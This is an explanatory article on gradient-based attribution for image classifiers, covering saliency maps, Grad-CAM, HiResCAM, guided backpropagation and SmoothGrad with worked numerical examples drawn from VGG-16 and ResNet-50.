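# Grad-CAM and saliency maps: attributing a class score to a network's activations with gradients

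## Class scores, activation maps and gradients

Saliency maps and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) are heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced an image classifier, a neural network that assigns the image to one of a fixed list of classes. The network gives each class a score, and both methods use derivatives of that score, which are the rates at which it changes when a single number in the image or inside the network changes. A saliency map shows the size of these rates at the pixels. Grad-CAM takes the rates at an inner layer, averages them, and uses the averages to weight the layer's outputs. Researchers use the maps mostly to check whether a classifier relies on the predicted object or on something that tends to appear alongside it.

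The term "saliency map" also has an older use. In vision science and part of computer vision, it means a map that predicts where people will look first in a picture. Researchers test these predictions against eye-tracking recordings. This kind of map describes human viewers and needs no classifier.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a block of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, with one grid each for red, green and blue. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a family of classifiers for images of this size. The sixteen-layer network, VGG-16, is simple enough to follow from end to end. Its only preprocessing is to subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel, so zero means the average colour, not black.

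The first layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network, has 64 filters. Each filter is a small block of weights covering 3 × 3 pixels. Birchfield (2026) points out in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that the filter must span all three colours, so it has 27 weights, plus a constant called the bias. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies the 27 numbers under the filter by the corresponding weights, then adds up the products and the bias. With a border of zeros around the image, this produces a 224 × 224 grid of sums for each filter. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero.

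The result is an activation map, often called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. The 64 filters give 64 maps, one per channel of the layer's output. The activation map of channel k, A^k, has H rows and W columns. The layer's K maps together form the activation tensor A, with dimensions K × H × W.

Training on labelled images sets the weights, and a filter has the same weights at every position. Birchfield notes that if the image moves two pixels to the right, the activations do too. Heat maps depend on this property because it ties a position in an activation map to a place in the image.

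VGG-16 applies max-pooling between blocks of convolutional layers. This divides each map into 2 × 2 squares and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the map's height and width. The next block has twice as many channels, up to a limit of 512.

| Stage of VGG-16 | Channels × height × width | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| Convolutions, block 1 | 64 × 224 × 224 | 3,211,264 |
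| Convolutions, block 2 | 128 × 112 × 112 | 1,605,632 |
| Convolutions, block 3 | 256 × 56 × 56 | 802,816 |
| Convolutions, block 4 | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 |
| Convolutions, block 5 | 512 × 14 × 14 | 100,352 |
| After the last max-pooling | 512 × 7 × 7 | 25,088 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, follow the same rule in their ResNets, doubling the number of filters whenever the maps halve in size so that the computing time per layer stays constant. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that all the architectures it covers before ResNet also reduce resolution while increasing the number of channels.

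Each activation depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. Two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover 5 × 5 pixels, as Simonyan and Zisserman explain, and three cover 7 × 7. Pooling makes the region grow much faster. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 × 196 pixels, so a single activation in one of the layer's 14 × 14 maps can depend on a region nearly as wide as the whole picture.

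The head is the part of the network between a chosen layer and the class scores. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the head is one max-pooling followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. ResNet-50, by He and colleagues, has a much shorter head. Its last block produces 2,048 maps of 7 × 7. The head averages each map to one number, and a single linear layer turns these averages into 1,000 class scores. The algebra of gradient maps is simplest for a head like this one.

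The 1,000 numbers at the end are the class scores, or logits, and y^c stands for the score of class c. They can be negative and have no fixed total. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

P_c = exp(y^c) / Σ_j exp(y^j)

If three classes, dog, cat and bus, have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the cat score then falls to 1 and the others don't change, the probability of dog rises to 0.965. Because a class's probability can rise without any change in its own score, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score instead of the probability when they generated images to represent a class. They also tried maximising the probability, and report that the results "were not visually prominent".

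### The gradient as a linear approximation

The derivative of a class score with respect to one number that feeds into it, such as the red value of one pixel, measures how the score responds to a small change in that number when everything else stays fixed. It is the value that the change in the score divided by the change in the number approaches as the change in the number shrinks to zero. If the derivative is 0.2, raising the pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. The gradient is the collection of all such derivatives, with 150,528 for the image or one per activation for an inner layer.

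A function of two variables shows what the gradient is good for. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, at the point (2, 3), where f is 6. The derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which is 3, and the derivative with respect to x2 is x1, which is 2. So the gradient at this point is (3, 2), and close by

f(x1, x2) ≈ 6 + 3(x1 − 2) + 2(x2 − 3)

At (2.1, 3.1) the formula gives 6.5, and the true value is 6.51. At (4, 5) it gives 16 instead of 20, and at (0, 0) it gives −6 instead of 0. The gradient describes the function near the current input and can be badly wrong farther away.

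Simonyan and colleagues justify the pixel saliency map with a linear approximation. If the class score were a linear function of the image, they argue, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly non-linear, so they approximate it near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels at that image.

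Networks like VGG-16 are piecewise linear, so the approximation is exact as long as no ReLU switches between passing its value on and outputting zero, and the largest value in each pooling square stays in the same position. It starts to fail once a ReLU switches or a maximum moves. VGG-16 has millions of ReLUs, so even quite a small change to the image will probably switch some of them.

### The backward pass

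The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes all the derivatives in the gradient in one sweep from the output towards the input. Nudging the pixel values one at a time would instead take 150,528 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation uses the chain rule. If x affects y through h, the derivative of y with respect to x is the product of the derivatives for the two steps. If x affects y by several routes, the products for the routes add up. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the derivative this way, as a sum over all the paths between two units, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its non-linear steps.

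A toy network makes this concrete. It has inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and computes

- z1 = x1 + x2 = 3 and z2 = x1 − x2 = −1,
- after the ReLU, h1 = 3 and h2 = 0,
- a dog score of 2h1 + 5h2 = 6 and a cat score of h2 − h1 = −3.

To find the gradient of the dog score, the backward pass starts with 1 at dog and 0 at cat, so the cat score contributes nothing. The derivatives with respect to h1 and h2 are the weights, 2 and 5. The ReLU passes the 2 back unchanged because z1 was positive, and replaces the 5 with 0 because z2 was negative. Adding the paths through z1 and z2 gives a derivative of 2 · 1 + 0 · 1 = 2 for x1 and 2 · 1 + 0 · (−1) = 2 for x2. As a check on the first, raising x1 to 1.1 raises the dog score to 6.2.

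The sweep can stop at any layer. Stopping at h yields (2, 5), the gradient with respect to the hidden activations. Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer. Training uses the same procedure to find how a measure of error changes with the weights. For a heat map, the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are taken with respect to the pixels or the activations.

Simonyan and colleagues write out the gradient rule for each kind of layer in a convolutional classifier. In a convolution, one input value enters several of the weighted sums, up to nine for each 3 × 3 filter. Its gradient is the total of each sum's gradient times the weight connecting the input to that sum. For a whole map, this amounts to another convolution with the filter flipped. A ReLU passes the gradient on unchanged where its input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends the gradient to the position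 that held the largest value. If a square holds 1, 4, 2 and 0, and the gradient at its output is 0.7, the position of the 4 receives 0.7 and the others receive zero.

Two images generally have different gradients for the same class, even though the weights are the same, because the image determines which ReLUs are active and which positions max pooling selects.

### Sensitivity and contribution

In the toy network, h2 has the largest derivative, 5, but its value is 0. A small increase in h2 would raise the dog score more than an equal increase in h1, even though all 6 points of the current score come from h1. Sensitivity is how much a small change in a number would change the output, while contribution is how much the number's current value adds to it. Much of the disagreement between gradient maps comes from this difference.

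A linear model, y = w1x1 + w2x2, shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Ancona and colleagues use the example of the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, C = 1.05x1 + 10x2. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts invested. If someone puts 20,000 into x1 and 500 into x2, the contributions are 21,000 and 5,000. An extra unit of money would yield far more in x2, even though most of the capital comes from x1.

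The output's sensitivity to an input and that input's contribution can also differ in sign. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of a linear model with weights 1 and −1 and the input (1, −1). The output is 2, and each input contributes +1, even though the second has a negative weight. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units differ too, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

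*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses a network that detects cars to explain that sensitivities show what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the consequence in a regression example where three variables have linear effects. The plain gradient gave each variable a relevance of about one throughout, so it could not show how much a variable had added to any particular prediction.

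The usual remedy is to multiply each derivative by the corresponding value. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) describes this step as turning a gradient into an estimate of a change in the output. Montavon and colleagues show that the products add up to exactly the output in a ReLU network without biases. The toy network is an example, with 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 6. Real classifiers have biases, which leave a difference between the sum and the output, and for other functions the sum can be far off. The function x1 · x2 has an output of 6 at (2, 3), but the products are 6 and 6, which add up to 12.

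A contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured against. In a linear model, the weight times the value is the drop in the output when the value is set to zero. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that switching a feature off means giving it some baseline value, which need not be zero. For VGG-16, setting a pixel to zero gives it the average colour of the training images, and a different baseline colour would give different contributions. The function sin x1 + cos x2 at (0, 0) fits the derivatives in an example from *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. The output is 1, all of it from the cosine, and the derivatives are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Multiplying the derivatives by the values gives zero for both variables, because both are already at the zero baseline. Sensitivity doesn't depend on a baseline, which may be one reason why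 people so often use the plain gradient even when they want a contribution.

The two quantities have no settled names. Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivity "local" and the contribution "global", but *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls a linear model's weight "global" and the weight times the value "local". Montavon and colleagues use "saliency" for the input value itself, so in their terms relevance is sensitivity times saliency.

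## Saliency maps from gradients at the pixels

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, while a heat map needs one number. For an image with m rows and n columns, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of all 3 × m × n derivatives and keep the largest of the three at each position:

M_ij = max_k |∂y^c / ∂x_kij|

Here k runs over the three colours. The saliency map of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 values.

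Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives as the ones that need to change least to affect the class score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The network needs only images with class labels for training. For their published examples, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

### What the absolute value and the maximum discard

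Suppose three pixels have the derivatives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5, 0) for red, green and blue. All three get a saliency of 0.5. But raising all the colours of a pixel by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.015 for the first pixel, lowers it by about 0.005 for the second, and leaves it about the same for the third. Saliency misses these differences because taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, and taking the maximum discards which colour was responsible and how the other two affect the score.

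Whether to keep the sign of the derivative depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that for a set of handwritten digits that are always white, a positive derivative always counts in favour of the class. For photographs from ImageNet, the large collection used to train most of these classifiers, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest that the sign there depends on the context, since a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones.

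*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared taking the largest absolute derivative over channels with summing the signed derivatives. The test counts a hit when the brightest point of the map falls on the named object or within 15 pixels of it. For VGG-16, the maximum scored 86.6% and the sum 76.8%. For ResNet-50, the scores were 83.9% and 80.0%. Each score is for the layer that suited that rule best, so the results support the maximum in general more than they support it for maps at the pixels.

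Displaying the map involves further choices. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a map can be almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for example at the 99th percentile. Some methods also multiply the derivatives by the pixel values, which makes the map sharper. Part of that sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the derivatives have none. If black pixels have the value zero, the product there is also zero, so a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

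### Finding objects with the map

Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localization task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet competition, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point for GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour:

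1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency as samples of the object's colours, and the pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background's.
2. They fitted a colour model to each group of samples, and GraphCut used the two models to assign every pixel to the object or the background.
3. They kept the largest connected piece of foreground and drew the box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. The top-5 localization error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with full supervision. Their entry from the previous year, a fully supervised system without a deep network, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. A network trained without boxes could therefore locate objects about as well as an older system trained with them. The network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images, which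 suggests that most of the failures were in the boxes. The result reflects the map and GraphCut together, and it is now of historical interest.

A saliency map can be faithful to a classifier without locating the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water rather than the boat. One way to test faithfulness is to plant a clue whose position is known. Birchfield, whose lecture notes are largely the work of an AI model, describes a small network trained to tell cats from automobiles, with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile image in the training set. The network came to depend on the square, with an accuracy of 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. The peak of its saliency map fell inside the square in 96% of the marked images, but never did for a network trained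 without the square.

On clean images, without the square, the peak still fell on that corner 56% of the time. This fits the earlier distinction between sensitivity and contribution. Drawing a white square there would change the score a lot, so the derivatives can be large even though nothing in the corner contributes to the current prediction. The experiment used tiny photographs and only two classes, so it is weak evidence of how often the maps would reveal a subtler shortcut in a large network.

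### Three ways back through a ReLU

Two other methods produce pictures at the pixels with almost the same backward pass. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) presented DeconvNet as a way to see which pattern in an image had caused a given activation. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network in reverse. At each max-pooling layer they put the signal back where the largest value had been, then replaced negative values with zero and applied the flipped filters. They replaced the negative values because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't be either.

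Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet matches the ordinary backward pass except at the ReLU. The gradient rule blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. DeconvNet blocks it where the backward signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had built classifiers without max-pooling and wanted a variant of DeconvNet that would work on a broader range of networks.

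The toy network from the previous section needs two more hidden units to show all the cases. The ReLU inputs are now z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, z3 = x2 and z4 = −x2, and the dog score is 2h1 + 5h2 − h3 − 3h4, which equals 4 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The signals reaching the four ReLUs from above are the weights 2, 5, −1 and −3.

| | Forward input | Signal from above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
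|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU 2 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| ReLU 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU 4 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result at x1 | | | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Result at x2 | | | 1 | −3 | 2 |

Of these three methods, only the plain gradient gives the derivatives of the dog score. Raising x2 to 2.1 raises the score to 4.1, matching its derivative of 1. DeconvNet gives x2 a value of −3, which has the wrong sign. Guided backpropagation omits the negative path through h3 and gives both inputs the same value.

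Guided backpropagation can also erase the difference between two classes. Let the bus score be 3h1 − 2h2 − 4h3 + h4. Its gradient is (3, −1), while the dog's is (2, 1). Guided backpropagation gives (3, 3) for bus and (2, 2) for dog, so the two maps are identical once they are scaled to the same overall brightness.

### Why the modified rules recover edges

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, often with crisp outlines of the object. Nie, Zhang and Patel argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that these outlines partly copy the input image and have little to do with the classification.

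The argument starts from a small convolutional network with random weights. Random filters average out to zero, but the ones that respond positively to a given image patch tend to resemble it. For example, if a patch has two pixels with the values 2 and 0, and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the filters that start with 1 give a positive sum. Their average is (1, 0), which is the patch at half strength. With many filters, the same happens for any patch.

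Guided backpropagation adds up only filters that responded to the patch and have positive signals, so their sum is a copy of the patch, and the patches together make up the image. The plain gradient uses the same filters, but in a random network about half their signals are negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet keeps only positive signals but includes filters that didn't respond to the patch, so it also gives noise. With max-pooling, however, the largest value in a pooling square nearly always comes from a filter that did respond. DeconvNet then recovers the image too, with some texture-like artefacts.

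The copy needs few filters because each one covers only a few pixels. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 filters over three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

Training makes the copy selective, because the filters in the first layer of a trained network respond mostly to edges. Patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The result looks like a drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues also explain why the drawing hardly depends on the class. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, the incoming weights of different units have nearly the same distribution, so each unit sends back nearly the same picture, and all sums of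 these pictures with positive weights look alike. This step is the weakest part of the theory, since it rests on comparing histograms for two randomly chosen units.

Experiments also suggest that maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet depend little on the class being explained. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for either of these methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same. Randomization tests, which replace trained weights with random ones, also count against guided backpropagation. It is now used mainly to add fine detail, for instance in Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its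 map by a Grad-CAM map.

### Do plain gradient maps differ between classes?

The evidence on the plain gradient is mixed. An earlier study, Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), conflicts with the result of Nie and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues cite it as finding that maps for different classes look indistinguishable with all three rules, including the plain gradient.

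Later measurements mostly favored the plain gradient over guided backpropagation. Rebuffi and colleagues correlated each image's VGG-16 map for its highest-scoring class with the map for its lowest-scoring class, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation was close to 1 for guided backpropagation at every layer, and negative for the gradient summed over channels. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) made a similar comparison and also found guided backpropagation the least sensitive to the class. Its maps of one image were almost identical for "cat", the most likely label, and "bed", the least likely.

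Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies compare different things. Suppose the derivatives at three pixels are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 for one class and −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 for another. The gradients have opposite signs but the same absolute values, so the two saliency maps are identical. Signed maps can therefore be negatively correlated even when the saliency maps look alike. The distance that Nie and colleagues use also has a weakness, because two speckled maps can differ at nearly every pixel and still seem to a viewer to cover the same region.

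We can also expect some similarity between the maps for different classes, because all the class scores come from the same activations, and a ReLU that is off for an image blocks the gradient of every class score. Rebuffi and colleagues add that the features a network learns are less specific to a class the closer they are to the input.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

A raw saliency map usually looks like scattered bright specks, somewhat denser over the object. Smilkov and colleagues consider several explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, in which case the map is accurate. An important feature may have a small derivative because the score has levelled off, a problem that integrated gradients addresses by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline image. Or the derivatives may fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, so that their values at any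 one image mean little.

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) illustrates the fluctuations. Its graph stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its derivative, 1 + cos(100x), swings between 0 and 2. Someone who looked at the derivative at a single point could conclude that x has no effect, or twice its real effect.

Smilkov and colleagues found such swings in a real classifier. They moved in small steps from one photograph to a slightly altered copy that looked the same to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed substantially.

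Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, give a theoretical reason why gradients in deep ReLU networks can behave like this. A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. In their model, any given input activates half the ReLUs in each layer, and half of those are also active for a second, different input. The share of paths that the two inputs have in common therefore halves with each layer, and after L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

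ResNets are much less prone to shattering. They add each block's input to its output, so part of the signal skips the ReLUs. If they also use batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues confirmed the difference in convolutional networks with up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The gradients of plain networks quickly lost their structure with depth, while those of ResNets still had some visible structure at 50 layers.

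This only partly supports the idea of fluctuating derivatives. The analysis applies to random weights before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. It also compares gradients at different inputs, while the specks in a saliency map are differences between the derivatives at neighbouring pixels of the same input. The analysis has no bearing on whether two classes get similar maps.

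### Averaging over noisy copies

If the fluctuations are the problem, averaging should help. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∂y^c/∂x, evaluated at x + ε_i

The noise ε_i has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the example above, noise with σ = 0.1 covers several full swings of the cosine. The derivatives of 50 copies average about 1, the slope of the underlying line, with a typical error of 0.1. The averaging must come before the absolute value, because positive and negative fluctuations can't cancel once their signs are removed.

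Smilkov and colleagues got good results when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the best noise level varied from image to image. Averaging more than 50 copies changed the maps little, so a map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation could give sharper maps but tended to fail on objects against a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

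All these judgements were by eye, because there was no correct map to compare with, and a cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. SmoothGrad's average gradient over noisy copies of the image estimates the gradient of the average score over those copies, so its map describes a blurred version of the class score. Blurring improves the map if the fluctuations it removes are meaningless, but it also hides any fine pattern of pixels that the network uses.

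*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, for example making a white pixel brighter than white, and that gradients at these invalid images add a new kind of noise to the map. The paper measures this new noise by the probability that a sample is out of range, and reports values as high as 12.62%.

Smoothing also does not guarantee that a saliency map highlights only the object of the chosen class. Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad separated two objects in one image better than the methods they compared it with. But *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) shows an image of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat for which SmoothGrad's map for the cat class highlights both animals.

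## The gradient at a convolutional layer and its dimensions

When the backward pass stops at a convolutional layer, it yields one derivative for each activation:

G^k_ij = ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

Here k is the channel, i the row and j the column. The derivatives form the gradient tensor G. Every activation has one derivative, so G has the same dimensions as the activation tensor A, K × H × W. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, both are 512 × 14 × 14. The head doesn't affect these dimensions, whether it has one linear layer or twenty layers.

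G is the gradient with respect to the activations, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. A filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so each weight has a single derivative that isn't tied to any one position. A filter in VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 of these weight derivatives, while its activation map has 14 × 14 = 196 entries in G, one for each position.

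### Gradient times activation

As with the pixels, multiplying each derivative by the corresponding activation estimates that activation's contribution to the class score. This product, G^k_ij · A^k_ij, is the activation's attribution. There are again K × H × W products, and people usually add them up in some way before looking at them.

A small example shows the possible sums. A layer has two channels of 2 × 2 activations:

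- A^1 = [[2, 0], [4, 1]]
- A^2 = [[0, 3], [1, 2]]

The head is a single linear layer without a bias. The derivatives of a linear function are its weights, so the weights are also the entries of G:

- G^1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]]
- G^2 = [[0, 2], [0, −4]]

| Position | A^1 | G^1 | Product | A^2 | G^2 | Product | Sum over channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
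| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| Sum over positions | | | 8 | | | −2 | 6 |

Adding up the products over the channels gives one number per position, here [[8, 6], [0, −8]]. This is the gradient-times-activation map, with dimensions H × W:

M_ij = Σ_k G^k_ij · A^k_ij

Draelos and Carin (2020) published it for convolutional layers as HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Grad-CAM averages each G^k over its positions before multiplying, which generally gives a different map.

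Summing over the positions instead gives K channel attributions, here 8 and −2. Summing over both positions and channels gives the class score, 6.

The largest activation in the example, the 4 at the bottom left, contributes nothing because its weight is zero. A heat map of the activations alone would highlight that position.

Both partial sums lose information. The second channel's −2 combines a contribution of 6 in one corner with −8 in another. Even the map and the channel attributions together don't determine the products. Products of [[7, 1], [0, 0]] for the first channel and [[1, 5], [0, −8]] for the second would give the same map, [[8, 6], [0, −8]], and the same channel attributions, 8 and −2.

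Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, used both sums to explore GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They describe a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position and one for channel. They call the sum over channels spatial attribution and the sum over positions channel attribution. They computed spatial attributions for all 1,000 classes, which gave each position a list of 1,000 numbers, and then compressed the lists so that one picture could show which positions support different classes. Using channel attribution, they found, for example, that a channel responding to floppy ears supported the class "labrador retriever".

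Olah and colleagues call both sums "extremely lossy", because the first loses which feature mattered and the second loses where it was. Showing every product separately would overwhelm the viewer with tens of thousands of numbers. As a compromise, they use matrix factorization to find a few groups of positions and channels that vary together in the image. They suggest factorizing the activations to show what the network detected, the gradient to show what would change its behaviour, and the products to show what caused its present behaviour.

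### Dimensions for batches, classes and scans

The same rules give the dimensions in larger cases. In the last row of the table, D is the number of positions along the depth of a three-dimensional scan.

| Case | A | G | Position map | Channel attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 512 × 14 × 14 | 512 × 14 × 14 | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, last block | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
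| VGG-16, batch of 32 images | 32 × 512 × 14 × 14 | 32 × 512 × 14 × 14 | 32 × 14 × 14 | 32 × 512 |
| VGG-16, one image, all 1,000 classes | 512 × 14 × 14 | 1,000 × 512 × 14 × 14 | 1,000 × 14 × 14 | 1,000 × 512 |
| 3D scan, one class | K × D × H × W | K × D × H × W | D × H × W | K |

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 happen to have the same number of activations at these layers, 100,352, but ResNet-50's map has a quarter as many positions.

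A batch of 32 images needs only one backward pass. Outside training, no image's score depends on another image's activations, so one can add up the 32 scores and take the gradient of the total. Computing maps for all 1,000 classes takes more work. The classes share the same activations, but each has its own derivatives, about 100 million in total. An ordinary backward pass starts from one score, so getting them all takes 1,000 passes. Draelos and Carin note that the formula works with any number of spatial dimensions, and they apply it to chest CT volumes.

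### Setting an activation to zero

The product of gradient and activation is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the activation were zero. Zeroing A^k_ij changes the activation by −A^k_ij, so the score changes by about −G^k_ij · A^k_ij. The estimate is exact if the head is linear. In the example, zeroing the 3 at the top right lowers the score from 6 to 0, and zeroing the 2 at the bottom right raises it from 6 to 14.

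The estimate can be far off when the head contains ReLUs or max-pooling. Suppose the score is the larger of two activations, 5 and 4. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so the products are 5 and 0. Setting the first activation to zero lowers the score by only 1, however, because the score becomes 4. A ReLU can cause a similar error. If the score is ReLU(a − b) with a = 3 and b = 2, the score is 1 and the products are 3 and −2. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 1 instead of 3, because the ReLU keeps the score from falling below zero.

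VGG-16's head begins with max-pooling over 2 × 2 squares, so at least three quarters of the entries of G are zero. An activation slightly smaller than the largest in its square gets an attribution of zero, even though the score would drop only slightly if it replaced the largest.

Olah and colleagues discuss a more general form of this problem. When inputs interact, the contribution of each one can depend on the order in which they are switched on or off. This doesn't concern them between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. In their experience, attributions to high-level features near the output are also much more consistent than attributions to the input, though they give no measurements.

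### Why the products add up to the score

In both of the examples where the estimate failed, the products still add up to the score: 5 + 0 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. This holds for every head made of linear, ReLU and pooling layers without biases. The proof multiplies all the activations by the same positive number t and follows the effect through the head:

1. A linear layer without biases computes weighted sums of its inputs, so its outputs are also multiplied by t. Average pooling is a weighted sum too.
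2. A ReLU's input keeps its sign, so its output is either zero as before or t times as large.
3. In max-pooling, the same position still has the largest value, which is now t times as large.

The whole head therefore satisfies

y^c(tA) = t · y^c(A)

Now take the derivative of both sides with respect to t. On the right, this is y^c(A). On the left, each activation tA^k_ij grows at the rate A^k_ij, so by the chain rule the score grows at the rate of the sum of all A^k_ij times the corresponding derivatives at tA. At t = 1, these derivatives are the entries of G, and the two sides give

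Σ_k Σ_i Σ_j G^k_ij · A^k_ij = y^c(A)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the same scaling argument to prove the result for a complete ReLU network and its input. The argument also holds when starting from any inner layer.

The derivative doesn't exist where a ReLU's input is exactly zero or where two values tie for the maximum in max-pooling. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) notes that standard software handles these cases by convention. The software sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to zero, and max-pooling records which position it selected. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, must be inactive, or separate passes will use different sets of units.

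The result also depends on using the true gradient of the score. Probabilities don't scale with the activations. For the earlier scores of 5, 3 and 1 for dog, cat and bus, assuming a head without biases, the products for the probability of dog add up to 0.258, but the probability is 0.867. Changing the backward rules also changes the sum. Olah and colleagues did this for their spatial attributions because max-pooling left noise and checkerboard patterns in GoogLeNet's gradients. They shared each gradient among the inputs of a pooling operation in proportion to their activations. In the earlier pooling example, with values of 1, 4, 2 and 0 and a gradient of 0.7, the products add up to 0.7 · 4 = 2.8 under the ordinary rule. Proportional shares give gradients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the products add up to 2.1.

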